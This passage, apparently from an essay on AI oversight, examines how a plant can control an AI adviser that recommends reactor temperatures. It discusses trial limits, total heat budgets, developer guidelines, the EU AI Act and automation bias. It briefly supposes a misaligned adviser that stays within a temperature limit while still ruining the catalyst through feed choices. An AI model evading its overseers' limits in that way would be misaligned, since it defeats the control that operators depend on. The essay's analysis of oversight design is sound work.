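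A week-long trial at the hotter setting is low-risk because it does so little damage to the catalyst, but that damage is also too small to detect. Even if inspectors could compare two otherwise identical beds, one at each temperature, and detect a difference once the hotter one had lost an extra 5 percent of its life, they would have to wait about 15 weeks if the activation energy were 150 kJ/mol and about 85 weeks if it were 30 kJ/mol. A plant manager who approved the hotter setting after a successful week would have tested only its effect on yield.

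A longer trial on a small sample partly solves this problem. Engineers could keep some of the catalyst in a bench reactor at 510 °C, on the same feed, and inspect it after a few months while the main reactor stayed at 500 °C. The plant would get the result late, but before it had risked the whole bed.

#### Fixed limits

Limits on what the adviser may change work even when nobody can judge its advice, provided someone knows what range is safe. Google's cooling software and the OperAItor framework both have such limits. Choosing what to limit is the difficult part. If the rule allows steps of up to five degrees, ten five-degree increases that each look modest will take the reactor from 500 to 550 °C, where sintering runs between 1.3 and 4.1 times as fast.

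A limit on the total avoids this. The plant could allow no temperature above 510 °C and no more than 30 days a quarter above 500 °C. Based on the figures in the table, the extra heat could then shorten the catalyst's life by at most about ten days a quarter, whether the adviser was accurate, mistaken or misaligned. But the limit also prevents a good adviser from using more than 30 hot days a quarter. And it protects only against the harm its designers had in mind, so an adviser could still ruin the catalyst through a poor choice of feed without exceeding the limit.

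### What developers ask of their models

Some AI developers publish rules for their models' behavior, including several that bear on advice. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when it matters and not to flatter users by agreeing with them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls for calibrated uncertainty and honest disagreement, and discourages dependence that a person would not endorse on reflection.

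Users could still rely badly on a model that followed all of these rules. The experiment by Behzad and colleagues suggests that stating uncertainty helps people when it is done in the right places and misleads them when it isn't. Disagreement helped the students in the debugging experiment, but most of them didn't notice the difference. Users are therefore unlikely to rate the better behaviour higher, which matters if developers train models on those ratings.

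None of the experiments discussed here compared how people relied on a model before and after its developer adopted a published guideline. Fike and colleagues call for studies that directly compare confidence displays, prompts for disagreement and reflection after errors, and that measure reliance rather than how credible users find the system.

The rule on dependence is the hardest to apply in a control room. A student may be better off if a chatbot encourages them to work something out alone, but a plant buys an adviser to get a recommendation every time. Its operators can lose the skill of choosing a temperature even if every recommendation is honest and suitably modest. The plant therefore has to give them practice, for example by having them choose without the adviser on some shifts.

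### Whether a duty of oversight can work

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the Act's term for the tendency to rely on a system automatically), interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, but it may not include an adviser that only improves a chemical reactor's yield.

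The requirement to stay aware of automation bias has the least supporting evidence. The 2010 review and the AutoCAMS experiments both suggest that instructions and warnings do not prevent the bias. The legal power to override advice is more useful, but an operator who cannot tell good temperature advice from bad has no basis for deciding when to use it.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule is sensible for faces because a person can compare two pictures. But when two operators separately approve a ten-degree increase in temperature, their approval doesn't verify anything about the catalyst.

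In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. It advises plant owners to teach staff about the risks, make sure there is a good case for using AI, keep testing the models, and build in oversight and safeguards. Asking whether to use AI at all is valuable where outcomes are hard to test, because a plant can answer that question before anyone depends on the adviser. Continuous testing is difficult in these settings because someone has to know the right answers.

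Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from case studies of cars, airliners and missile defence that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors. Their account of Tesla shows how hard it is to repair oversight once a system is in use. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent alerts to keep drivers paying attention. Four months later the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the driver-assistance feature and the update. Overseeing a car is easier than overseeing the reactor, because the driver can see the road.

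A duty of oversight may do harm if it gives responsibility to someone who can't exercise it. If an operator signs for a hotter run and the catalyst later fails, the records will show that a qualified human approved the decision, but not whether that person could judge it. Regulators could instead ask plants to keep the reactor within a heat budget, record the operator's own choice before the advice appears, and open up a random sample of the equipment that the advice affected. People can do these things without knowing which recommendations are right, and an inspector can check whether they were done.
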